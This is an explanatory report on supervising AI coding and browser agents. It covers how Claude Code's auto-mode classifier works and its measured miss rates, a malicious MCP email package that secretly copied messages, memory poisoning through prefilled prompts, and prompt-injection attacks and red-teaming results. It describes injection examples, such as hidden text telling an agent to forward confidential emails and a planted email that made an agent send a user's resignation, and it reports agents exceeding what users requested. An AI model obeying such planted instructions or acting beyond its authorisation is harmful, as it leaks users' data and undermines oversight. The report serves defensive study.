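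Claude Code users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude presents for approval. They evidently read the plans, although a plan also offers more to disagree with than a single command. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent therefore covers only the requests that people still chose to see.

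Users may still have good reason to stop approving each step. According to the autonomy study, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is better evidence than an approval rate because it covers results as well as supervision, though Claude judged the results and Anthropic's staff are not typical users. Interruptions are harder to interpret. Users most often interrupted to supply or correct technical information (32 per cent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent), so most interruptions probably had little to do with danger.

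A stronger test of confidence would be whether people's supervision follows the agent's record. Well-founded trust should grow on the kinds of task where the agent has done well, stay limited elsewhere, and shrink when the agent gets worse. Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 offers a natural experiment. In Vanik's logs, interruptions rose as the work got worse, which suggests that at least one user was paying attention. Response times would also help, because someone who approves a long command within half a second can't have read it.

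If the refund shop has staff approve refunds, it can copy the testers' experiment by slipping a few plainly wrong refunds into the queue each week, blocking them in the payment system, and counting how many the staff catch.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a model called a classifier, rather than the user, judges Claude's actions. Auto mode began as a research preview on Anthropic's Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as less risky than skipping all permission checks. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations with special settings for health data.

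When Claude proposes an action, the program first applies the user's rules, which can allow the action, forbid it or require the program to ask the user. Built-in rules then allow routine actions, such as reading a project file. The classifier reviews the rest before they run. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's earlier tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions.

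The classifier doesn't receive Claude's own messages or reasoning, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because they might contain text planted by an attacker. Leaving both out improved the classifier's performance on Anthropic's tests, but it also removes some context. For example, if Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the name in a list or made it up.

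The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. It checks the action against rules on such things as destroying data, sending data out, weakening security and affecting other people's work. It then considers exceptions and what the user asked for. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise Claude to delete a batch of them from a shared server. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on every action that reaches it, and is told to block if in doubt. If the result is to block, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before deciding.

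Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at every check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic advises people who need a guarantee to write a permanent rule instead.

When the check blocks an action, Claude is supposed to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission requests again. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with other work. If the server doing the check returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, so a fault in the monitor doesn't let unchecked actions through.

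Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic called such questions an important kind of oversight and found that Claude asked them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A full comparison of auto mode with manual approval would therefore include the mistakes those questions used to prevent.

### Published error rates

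In March, Anthropic published error rates for the quick first check alone and for the two checks together, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

| Test set | Size | Measure | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

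The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action.

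The later figures come from different tests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the testers' experiment, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having them check as well would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either would have stopped a safe one. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

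Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. After Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The retest included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement is less likely to be limited to familiar examples.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have had more at stake.

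Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates in an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the unsafe actions. The classifier reviewed only some of the actions, and among those it missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they put permitted and forbidden targets close together on purpose. A monitor's error rate varies with the kind of work, so a company needs rates measured on requests like its own.

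### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful actions with a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. It will catch 80 and miss 20. It will also flag about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so staff will get about 5,080 alerts, of which only one in 64 is real. The general formula is:

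share of alerts that are real = h × c ÷ [h × c + (1 − h) × f]

Here h is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), c is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is its false alarm rate. If a developer tests the same monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, over 99 per cent of its alerts will be real, but that figure does not measure the workload in deployment.

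How often an agent oversteps is hard to know and depends heavily on the requests it gets. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents do more than a harmless request calls for, found that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1 per cent of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. A company whose test prompts are more explicit about permissions than its users' requests will underestimate how often its agent oversteps.

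At two minutes each, 5,080 alerts would take 169 hours to review. Like the testers, the reviewers would be watching a long series of harmless actions for a rare bad one. Auto mode avoids most of this work because Claude can usually respond to a false alarm by making another attempt, without involving a person.

The number of blocks doesn't show whether a monitor is useful, because some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10 per cent of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, each leading to about ten actions. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 40 actions would produce at least one false alarm in about 15 per cent of sessions, if the errors were independent. False alarms alone could therefore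 explain Gusto's figure. Somebody would have to examine a sample of the blocks to find out how many were justified.

### Thresholds and second checks

Catching more harmful actions in auto mode can mean raising many more false alarms. If Anthropic's March rates applied to the million actions above, the first check alone would catch about 93 of the 100 harmful actions and raise 85,000 false alarms. With the second check added, auto mode would catch 83 and raise 4,000 false alarms.

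Removing the second check would therefore add about 8,000 false alarms for each extra harmful action caught. If each false alarm costs a dollar of somebody's time, removing the check is worthwhile only when the average harmful action costs more than $8,000. Removing it would make no sense for refunds of up to $100, but it might for commands that could erase a company's records. A company should set stricter thresholds for actions that could do more damage. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier is never supposed to approve attempts to send code or secrets to outsiders.

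The second check works well partly because the first has already removed most of the harmless actions. About one in 10,000 of the original actions is harmful, compared with one in 900 of those that reach the second check. But both of auto mode's checks judge a proposed command mainly from text, which may not reveal what the command will do, and a more careful look at the same evidence can't supply the missing information.

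In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much that missing information helps. They paired 102 dangerous tasks with harmless ones that had exactly the same request and command. A model that judged from the conversation alone blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless commands. When the model also received a report of what the command had done in an isolated copy of the project, it blocked 1.0 per cent of the harmless commands and 84.3 per cent of the harmful ones. This approach can't undo effects outside the copy, so they cut off the copy's network access. The refund shop could similarly have the payment system prepare each refund and show the checker the resulting ledger entry before any money moves.

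### Estimating what the monitor missed

Reviewing alerts reveals false alarms but not misses. In the example, the 20 missed actions are among 994,920 that the monitor didn't flag. If staff reviewed a random 1,000 of these, they would have a 2 per cent chance of finding even one. They would need to review about 138,000 to have a 95 per cent chance.

Staff can do better by concentrating on actions that could cause serious harm. In the autonomy study, only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls on Anthropic's API appeared irreversible, or 8,000 in a million. Suppose that 12 of the 20 misses are among those 8,000. A random sample of 2,000 would include about three misses, which staff would multiply by four to get the correct total of 12. This estimate is rough, because the sample could easily have included one miss or six by chance. Staff should still review a few of the other actions in case they have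 misjudged which ones are dangerous.

Planting harmful actions, as the testers did, lets researchers measure the catch rate without a long search, but planted actions may be more obvious than real ones. Collections of real incidents leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic's 52 actions, for example, came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

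A company with two separate checks can also estimate the total from their overlap:

estimated total = number caught by check A × number caught by check B ÷ number caught by both

The testers' experiment shows how this method can go wrong, because the true total is known. The testers caught 143 commands, auto mode caught 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that auto mode missed 41, but it actually missed 116. The formula is accurate only if the two checks succeed independently, and the commands that people caught were mostly easy for auto mode to catch too. A company whose checks tend to catch the same things should treat the estimate as a minimum.

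### When the monitor needs testing again

The March error rates are for a classifier that has since changed. By September it ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic had added or revised rules over several releases. For instance, the classifier used to block every direct push to a project's main branch, but now it normally allows them, though it still checks their content. Since November, customers have also been able to choose a different model for the classifier, and those who do can't rely on error rates measured with the previous model.

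The same classifier can also perform differently when Claude Code's users or tasks change. Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved misreading the user's consent, so the way people phrase requests matters. As more managers, salespeople and lawyers use Claude Code, the classifier may have to interpret less precise instructions about technical work. People are also using Claude Code more to deploy and configure software, which changes the actions the classifier has to judge. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch "calibration decay", but it offers a theory without measurements.

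A better agent can make the monitor look worse. If harmful actions fall from 100 per million to ten, the monitor in the example will still raise about 5,000 false alarms but catch only eight harmful actions. One alert in 626 will be real, compared with one in 64 before, although the monitor is just as accurate. Reviewers may then start dismissing its alerts.

A company can separate these causes by keeping a set of past actions, each with its surrounding conversation and a correct verdict. It should run the set through the monitor whenever the classifier or its rules change, and compare the catch rate and false alarm rate for each kind of action. If the results on the old set are unchanged but live alerts have doubled, the cause is probably a change in the agent, the users or their tasks. The company should then add recent cases, because the old set may no longer resemble the agent's current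 work. It also has to update the verdicts when its policy changes.

Results against attackers can go out of date especially quickly, because attackers adapt. According to Anthropic, which commissioned the test, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode in July 2026, and none succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that within weeks a researcher reported getting past auto mode in several of a small number of runs.

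## An email tool that changed after it was trusted

A monitor that checks an agent's requests can't detect what a tool does after receiving them. In September 2025, agents made ordinary requests to send messages through the email tool postmark-mcp, which secretly copied the messages to an outsider. The agents' models and prompts hadn't changed, but the tool's developer had added the copying in an update.

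### From first release to deletion

Companies use the Postmark service to send email such as receipts and password resets. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The package let an AI agent send email through its owner's Postmark account. According to Koi, the security company that exposed it, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's own project on GitHub and kept the name. The developer quickly released new versions, and every version up to 1.0.15 worked normally.

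Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that put an address at giftshop.club in the blind-copy field of outgoing emails. The agent had no way to notice the added address. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, in which the tool's reply to the agent contains only a confirmation, a message number, the visible recipient and the subject. The program also still reported its version to agents as 1.0.0. A second tool in the package, for sending emails from templates, didn't have the extra line, so a test that used only templates would not have revealed the blind copies.

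Koi's researchers read the code after the company's automated scanner flagged the new behaviour. They reported the package to npm and asked the developer for an explanation. The developer didn't answer but had deleted the package by 25 September. Copies already installed kept working. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, also gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

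By Snyk's dates, the tool's fifteen good versions spanned only about two days, although Koi writes that it had become part of developers' daily work. The number of releases is poor evidence of how long or how heavily anyone has used a tool.

### The estimated exposure

Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker. It assumed that 20 per cent of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of these 300 belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess. If only 2 per cent of the downloads were in use, the range would be 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

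The download count is more reliable, but it isn't the number of victims. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, which includes the harmless versions and counts anyone who installed several versions more than once. Postmark may be able to make a better estimate, because the copied emails passed through its servers, but its public statement gives no figure.

In that statement, Postmark denied any involvement and said it had not published its own tool on npm before the incident. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. It also told customers to avoid any package in its name that its official documentation doesn't list. A company that had checked that documentation before installing the package could have avoided the problem. Impersonation has continued since. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes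 a package that used the name of a well-known database tool and sent out details of the user's computer as soon as it was installed.

### What can change in a tool connection

The "mcp" in the package's name stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to an agent. The connection has several parts, and most of them can change without the agent's owner doing anything.

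| Part | In the email tool | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that prepares the message | The owner's computer automatically installs a new version |
| Dependencies | Other packages that the program uses | A reinstall fetches newer versions |
| Definition | The tool's name, description and inputs | The server sends a new definition |
| Permissions | The key to the Postmark account | The provider lets the same key do more |
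| Remote service | Postmark's servers | The operator changes the software, data or address |

The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that supports change notices should send them, but only to programs that have subscribed, so an agent's owner may never hear about a change. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that servers must indicate how long a program may keep a copy of the list.

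In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1 per cent (about a fifth of the whole registry) had changed their advertised description, packages or address. About 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but the registry data don't show which were takeovers. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so the figures leave out changes to a tool's inputs.

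Changes are also concentrated in a few servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that 75% of registry entries did not change over 89 days, while the most active 5% accounted for 60% of all changes. A company still can't ignore the stable entries, because a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

### Inventory, pinned versions and signatures

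An inventory lists every tool server that a company's agents use, with its publisher, version, permissions and the person responsible for it. It would have let a company quickly find and remove postmark-mcp and look for the developer's 31 other packages. An inventory reveals a change only if someone compares it with what is running.

Pinning means installing one exact version until somebody chooses another. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe from the update, but one that first installed the package a few days later could have pinned a malicious version. The package was on npm for about ten days, so a rule against installing anything less than two weeks old would have kept it out. Such a rule also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception.

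The pin also has to cover dependencies. In June 2026, an attacker added a malicious dependency to mastra, a package for building agents. The new entry specified a range of versions starting at 1.11.21, so npm installed the harmful 1.11.22 (Microsoft, 2026). The postmark-mcp package also listed all five of its dependencies as ranges.

Even a complete pin can't keep a remote service's behaviour from changing. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 pinned servers over eleven weeks, and seven tools began giving different answers. Three reported new weather data, as they should. One recommended different pages of Amazon's documentation, although its version hadn't changed. The other three changed after a reinstall because a dependency's version range allowed a newer library. None of the changes appeared malicious.

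A hash shows whether a file differs from the approved one, and a signature shows who released it. Either can expose a file that someone has swapped without changing the version number. If Postmark had published a signing key, a signature check could also have shown that postmark-mcp came from somebody else. But a signature doesn't guarantee that code is safe, and the developer could have validly signed version 1.0.16 with their own key. Signing does make a bad publisher easier to block, which Microsoft (2025) gave as a reason for planning to require signed code from servers in its Windows registry.

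### Comparing definitions and answers

The owner can save each tool's definition at approval and compare it with the current one. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that sits between agents and tools, includes an alert for any difference from the saved version. This catches new inputs and rewritten descriptions. Descriptions matter because the model reads them, so an attacker can hide instructions there. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious case of hidden instructions among 14,353 servers, though it could have missed disguised ones.

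The comparison would have missed the postmark-mcp update, which changed the tool's code but not its definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes signed definitions and fresh approval when a definition changes, but that isn't enough by itself. In the paper's own example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but starts uploading financial documents from the user's computer. If its definition also stays the same, a signature on the definition will still be valid.

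A more direct approach is to compare what the tool does. Chen and colleagues record a trusted tool's answers to as many as 512 test requests, then later repeat a random selection and look for differences. The chance of catching a change is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of requests affected)^(number of test requests)

If a change affects 5 per cent of requests, 32 random tests have an 81 per cent chance of revealing it. In a trial with 16 agent tasks, altered tools supplied wrong values in 15 tasks without this testing and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose changes were not triggered by any of the test requests. The agent succeeded at every task by the benchmark's measure, so its success rate did not reveal the wrong values.

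This method would have missed postmark-mcp as well, because the tool returned the same response to the agent with or without the secret copy. A useful test would have been to send an email to an address the company controls and then look up every recipient in Postmark's records.

### Limits on outgoing data

A firewall that lets the email tool contact only Postmark wouldn't have stopped the copies, because Postmark's own servers delivered them. For the same reason, blocking giftshop.club on the company's network, as Snyk advised, would have done little to stop them. The firewall would, however, stop a version of the tool that sent copies straight to the attacker.

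The limit has to apply to the recipients. The refund shop could keep its Postmark key in a small program of its own, which would send messages only to the customer on the ticket. The email tool would then have to submit messages to this program, and an added blind copy would fail. An attacker who is also a customer could still receive another customer's details in an email that the rule allows.

The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before each call, to prevent leaks. With postmark-mcp, the user would have seen a normal recipient and message, because the code added the extra address afterwards.

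### When to ask for approval again

An owner who approved a tool in June approved the way it behaved then, so a significant change should need fresh approval. How to treat changes after approval is still on the agenda of the Model Context Protocol security group. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight clients and scanners. None of the six whose behaviour it could establish prompted for approval again when a tool began accepting more inputs, and the documentation for the other two described no such check.

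But asking reviewers to approve every change can make them less careful. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had answered many harmless requests rarely refused a dangerous one. The postmark-mcp developer released about 15 harmless updates in two days, so a reviewer might have been approving them automatically by the time version 1.0.16 arrived. An automatic code comparison that highlighted the new email address would have given the reviewer a specific change to judge.

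Ameur and colleagues try to reduce the number of requests by asking only when a tool gains new powers. Their rule lets an approval stand if:

values the new version accepts ⊆ values the old version accepted

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Suppose the shop's refund tool accepts an order number and an amount, and an update adds an optional bank account. Every old request still works, so a compatibility check finds no problem. But the agent can now send money somewhere new, so the rule requires new approval. If the update only lowers the maximum refund, the earlier approval remains valid.

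The researchers applied several rules to 604 releases of 39 server packages. Asking about every change to an existing tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests, and asking only about changed inputs would have produced 1,197. Their own rule produced 645. A compatibility check produced 617 but let through 412 changes that allowed a tool to accept something new. At least 76 of those affected an input with real consequences, such as one that controls where data goes. These came from a small number of servers, so the figures don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

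The rule ignores rewritten descriptions and can't detect new code behind an unchanged definition, so it would have kept approving postmark-mcp. The shop could use the rule to sort input changes, but should also require a code review before installing any new version of a tool that handles money or private messages.

### Edited, renamed and outdated data

The refund agent also relies on data it retrieves, which can change while every tool stays the same. Somebody might edit the returns policy. The order system might rename its "delivered_on" field, and an agent that looks for the old name could conclude that a parcel never arrived and issue a refund. The policy document can also become wrong if the company announces new rules elsewhere and nobody updates it. A hash check would miss this because the document hasn't changed.

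Memories are harder to check because they affect later conversations, when the user may have forgotten where they came from. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. A company's website would offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, an assistant that distrusts instructions in web pages may still obey it.

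Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in links in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Some requests inserted whole passages of advertising. Free tools generate the buttons, so adding one to a website takes little skill.

Microsoft counted attempts but gave no estimate of how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The search covered only links in email, so the total could be much higher. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It suggests security teams search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

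### Ordinary change or tampering?

You often can't tell from the content of a change whether it is legitimate. A new 45-day return window could be the company's decision or the work of someone who wants a late refund. Legitimacy depends on whether the person who made the change had the authority to do so, so the shop needs to record who changed each document and who approved it. For each memory, the shop should record the date and the conversation or page the memory came from.

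Several checks can catch both kinds of change, though none of them catches everything.

| Check | Ordinary change | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that expected fields and units are present | Catches renamed or missing fields | Misses false values in the right format |
| Compare a document with its approved copy | Catches edits, misses outdated rules | Catches edits made after approval |
| Check when somebody last reviewed it | Catches neglected policies | Misses recent edits |
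| Check who made and approved the change | Misses honest mistakes | Catches outsiders, may miss a stolen staff account |
| Rerun saved tickets | Catches wrong decisions on similar tickets | Catches the same, whatever the motive |
| Rerun tickets without stored memories | Shows which decisions depend on a memory | Can expose a planted preference |

The comparison has to suit the data. A returns policy should match its approved copy word for word, but a parcel's delivery status is supposed to change, so the shop should check its format and compare a sample with the courier's records. For the last check in the table, staff need to read the memories behind any decision that changes. They might find an advertisement, or they might find that the agent generalised too far without being manipulated, as when an agent remembered refunds for lost parcels and extended them to parcels that customers had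 signed for.

If the change is legitimate, the shop should correct the answers to its saved tickets, test the agent again and record a new baseline. If somebody has tampered with the data, the shop should first suspend refunds, restore the last approved copy and close off the access the person used. It then has to review every decision the agent has made since the change, which is possible only if the agent's traces record which documents and memories it used.

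## Prompt injection against browser agents

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Sending the agent an email may be enough, so the attacker doesn't need access to the company's tools or documents. Browser agents, which click, type and fill in forms on websites for a user, are especially exposed because they constantly read pages and messages from strangers. Test results for these attacks go out of date quickly.

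### Instructions from strangers

A language model receives its system prompt, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long input. Training teaches it to obey the user and not the page, but nothing guarantees that it will. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One of the emails contains white text that the user can't see but the agent can read. The text instructs the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before it drafts the replies. If the agent complies, the user still gets the drafts and may never notice the theft.

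Flaws of this kind have appeared in widely used products. EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an injection to steal data without any action by the user, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Advice to avoid suspicious links doesn't help against such an attack, because the assistant, rather than the user, reads the hostile text.

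The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can read, change and send. If the refund shop's agent could only read public web pages and summarise them, an injection could do little more than produce a misleading summary. If the agent can also read customers' order histories and send email, an attacker can have it email those histories out. If it can issue refunds, the attacker can take money directly. Attackers don't have to choose a victim either, because, as Anthropic points out, they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that follows the instructions in it.

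### OpenAI's cycle of attack and repair

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Within days, users were posting successful attacks. Fortune (2025) describes one in which a web page could get the agent to replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link, which would cause harm when the user later pasted it.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for such weaknesses itself. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to act as the attacker. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. The record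 gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

In one case, an attacker planted an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across the planted email and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent to ignore it, focusing on attacks that currently work. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model and other safeguards. The attacker then targets the updated agent. OpenAI can also add attacks it observes in the real world to this cycle. By December 2025, one round had produced a retrained model, which OpenAI had released to all Atlas users.

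The procedure is sound, but OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the retraining, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helped. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed, whereas Anthropic wrote a month earlier that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. The companies used different attackers, so both may be right, and a developer that can afford it should use both human testers and automated attackers.

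Atlas is no longer supported. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The desktop app's browser adds multiple tabs, downloads and better support for logging in to accounts. Each of these expands what an attacker can do through an injection, so a company that had approved Atlas for its staff should assess the replacement separately.

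### Anthropic's published rates

Anthropic has published more figures on prompt injection than its competitors. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what the large developers disclose about it. Anthropic reported tests in four settings (tool use, coding, control of a computer's screen, and browsing). OpenAI reported one score from one setting for GPT-5.5, and Google reported no scores for Gemini.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The table gives this rate for browsing, as published in three of Anthropic's reports. In 2025 the safeguards were classifiers that scanned web content for injections. In 2026 the safeguard was auto mode, which combines such scanners (Anthropic calls them probes) with a classifier that checks Claude's actions before they run.

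| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
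| | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

Only rates from the same test are comparable. Opus 4.8's rate is four times that of Opus 4.5, but the two models faced different attacks. In the November test, an automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. For the 2026 tests, Anthropic used attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and allowed ten attempts per environment. The July test used 129 environments and the September test 110.

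A more powerful model isn't reliably safer than a weaker one in the same test. In July, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5. Opus 5 still resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8, and the safeguards stopped almost every attack that got past any of the models.

The zeros are limited evidence of safety. Anthropic made 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 with auto mode in July, but the ten attempts in each environment are near-repeats, so it's safer to count 129 environments. Even if these were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They aren't a random sample, either. In the September test, red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then tried them on newer models, whereas an attacker today would develop attacks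 against the current product.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announces that every paid plan now includes the company's browser agent, which began as a pilot in 2025, and that the agent can act without asking for approval each time. The company says improved defences against prompt injection made it confident enough to extend the agent's permissions.

The figures also lag behind the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews two even newer models, from November.

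### Why a fixed set of attacks goes out of date

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 twice, which provides a rare example of an assessment going out of date. In November 2025, with the best safeguards then available, 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. When Anthropic later tested the model with its 2025 safeguards against the red-teamers' stronger attacks, 16.7 per cent succeeded, about twelve times the earlier rate. The settings differed, since the later run let the model reason at length and used a different grader. But the safeguards were also much less effective against the new attacks. In the first test they stopped more than 80 per cent of the attacks that beat the model alone, while in the second they reduced the success rate only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent.

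Anthropic retired the old test because none of its attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without safeguards. Fixed sets of attacks usually become too easy in this way, because developers add each successful attack to a library and train later models on it. The set then measures how well developers have dealt with old problems, but attackers have no reason to keep using methods that fail.

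*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic cites as a warning against fixed tests, found that most defences that did well on such tests failed once attackers adapted to the defence. A defence can pass a fixed test by learning the wording of known attacks without learning to ignore instructions from strangers, so a team can mistake a good score for a general gain in security.

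Anthropic has tested its models with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade trains on 40 coding scenarios by attacking earlier Claude models, then makes 200 attempts at each scenario against the latest ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that 2.68 per cent of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93 per cent of its attempts succeeded against the same model in the same scenarios. Adding the probes cut this to 18.21 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

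Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a forecast, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase their chance of getting caught. These are fair reasons not to expect a 91 per cent success rate in practice, but they don't justify relying on the 2.68 per cent rate, which came from an equally artificial test with a weaker attacker.

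The ranking of models changed too. With probes on, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant to the old attacker, and Fable 5.1 was among the least resistant. Fable 5.1 was the most resistant to the new attacker. A company that chose its model from the first table would have had to reconsider after the second.

In July, The Decoder ran the headline "Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection", based on the zero success rate in Anthropic's browser test. The stronger version of Shade attacked coding agents, so it doesn't refute that result, but it does show that a low success rate is weak evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet. Anthropic's browser agent would need a comparable test before anyone could call the problem solved.

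### Attacks from public competitions

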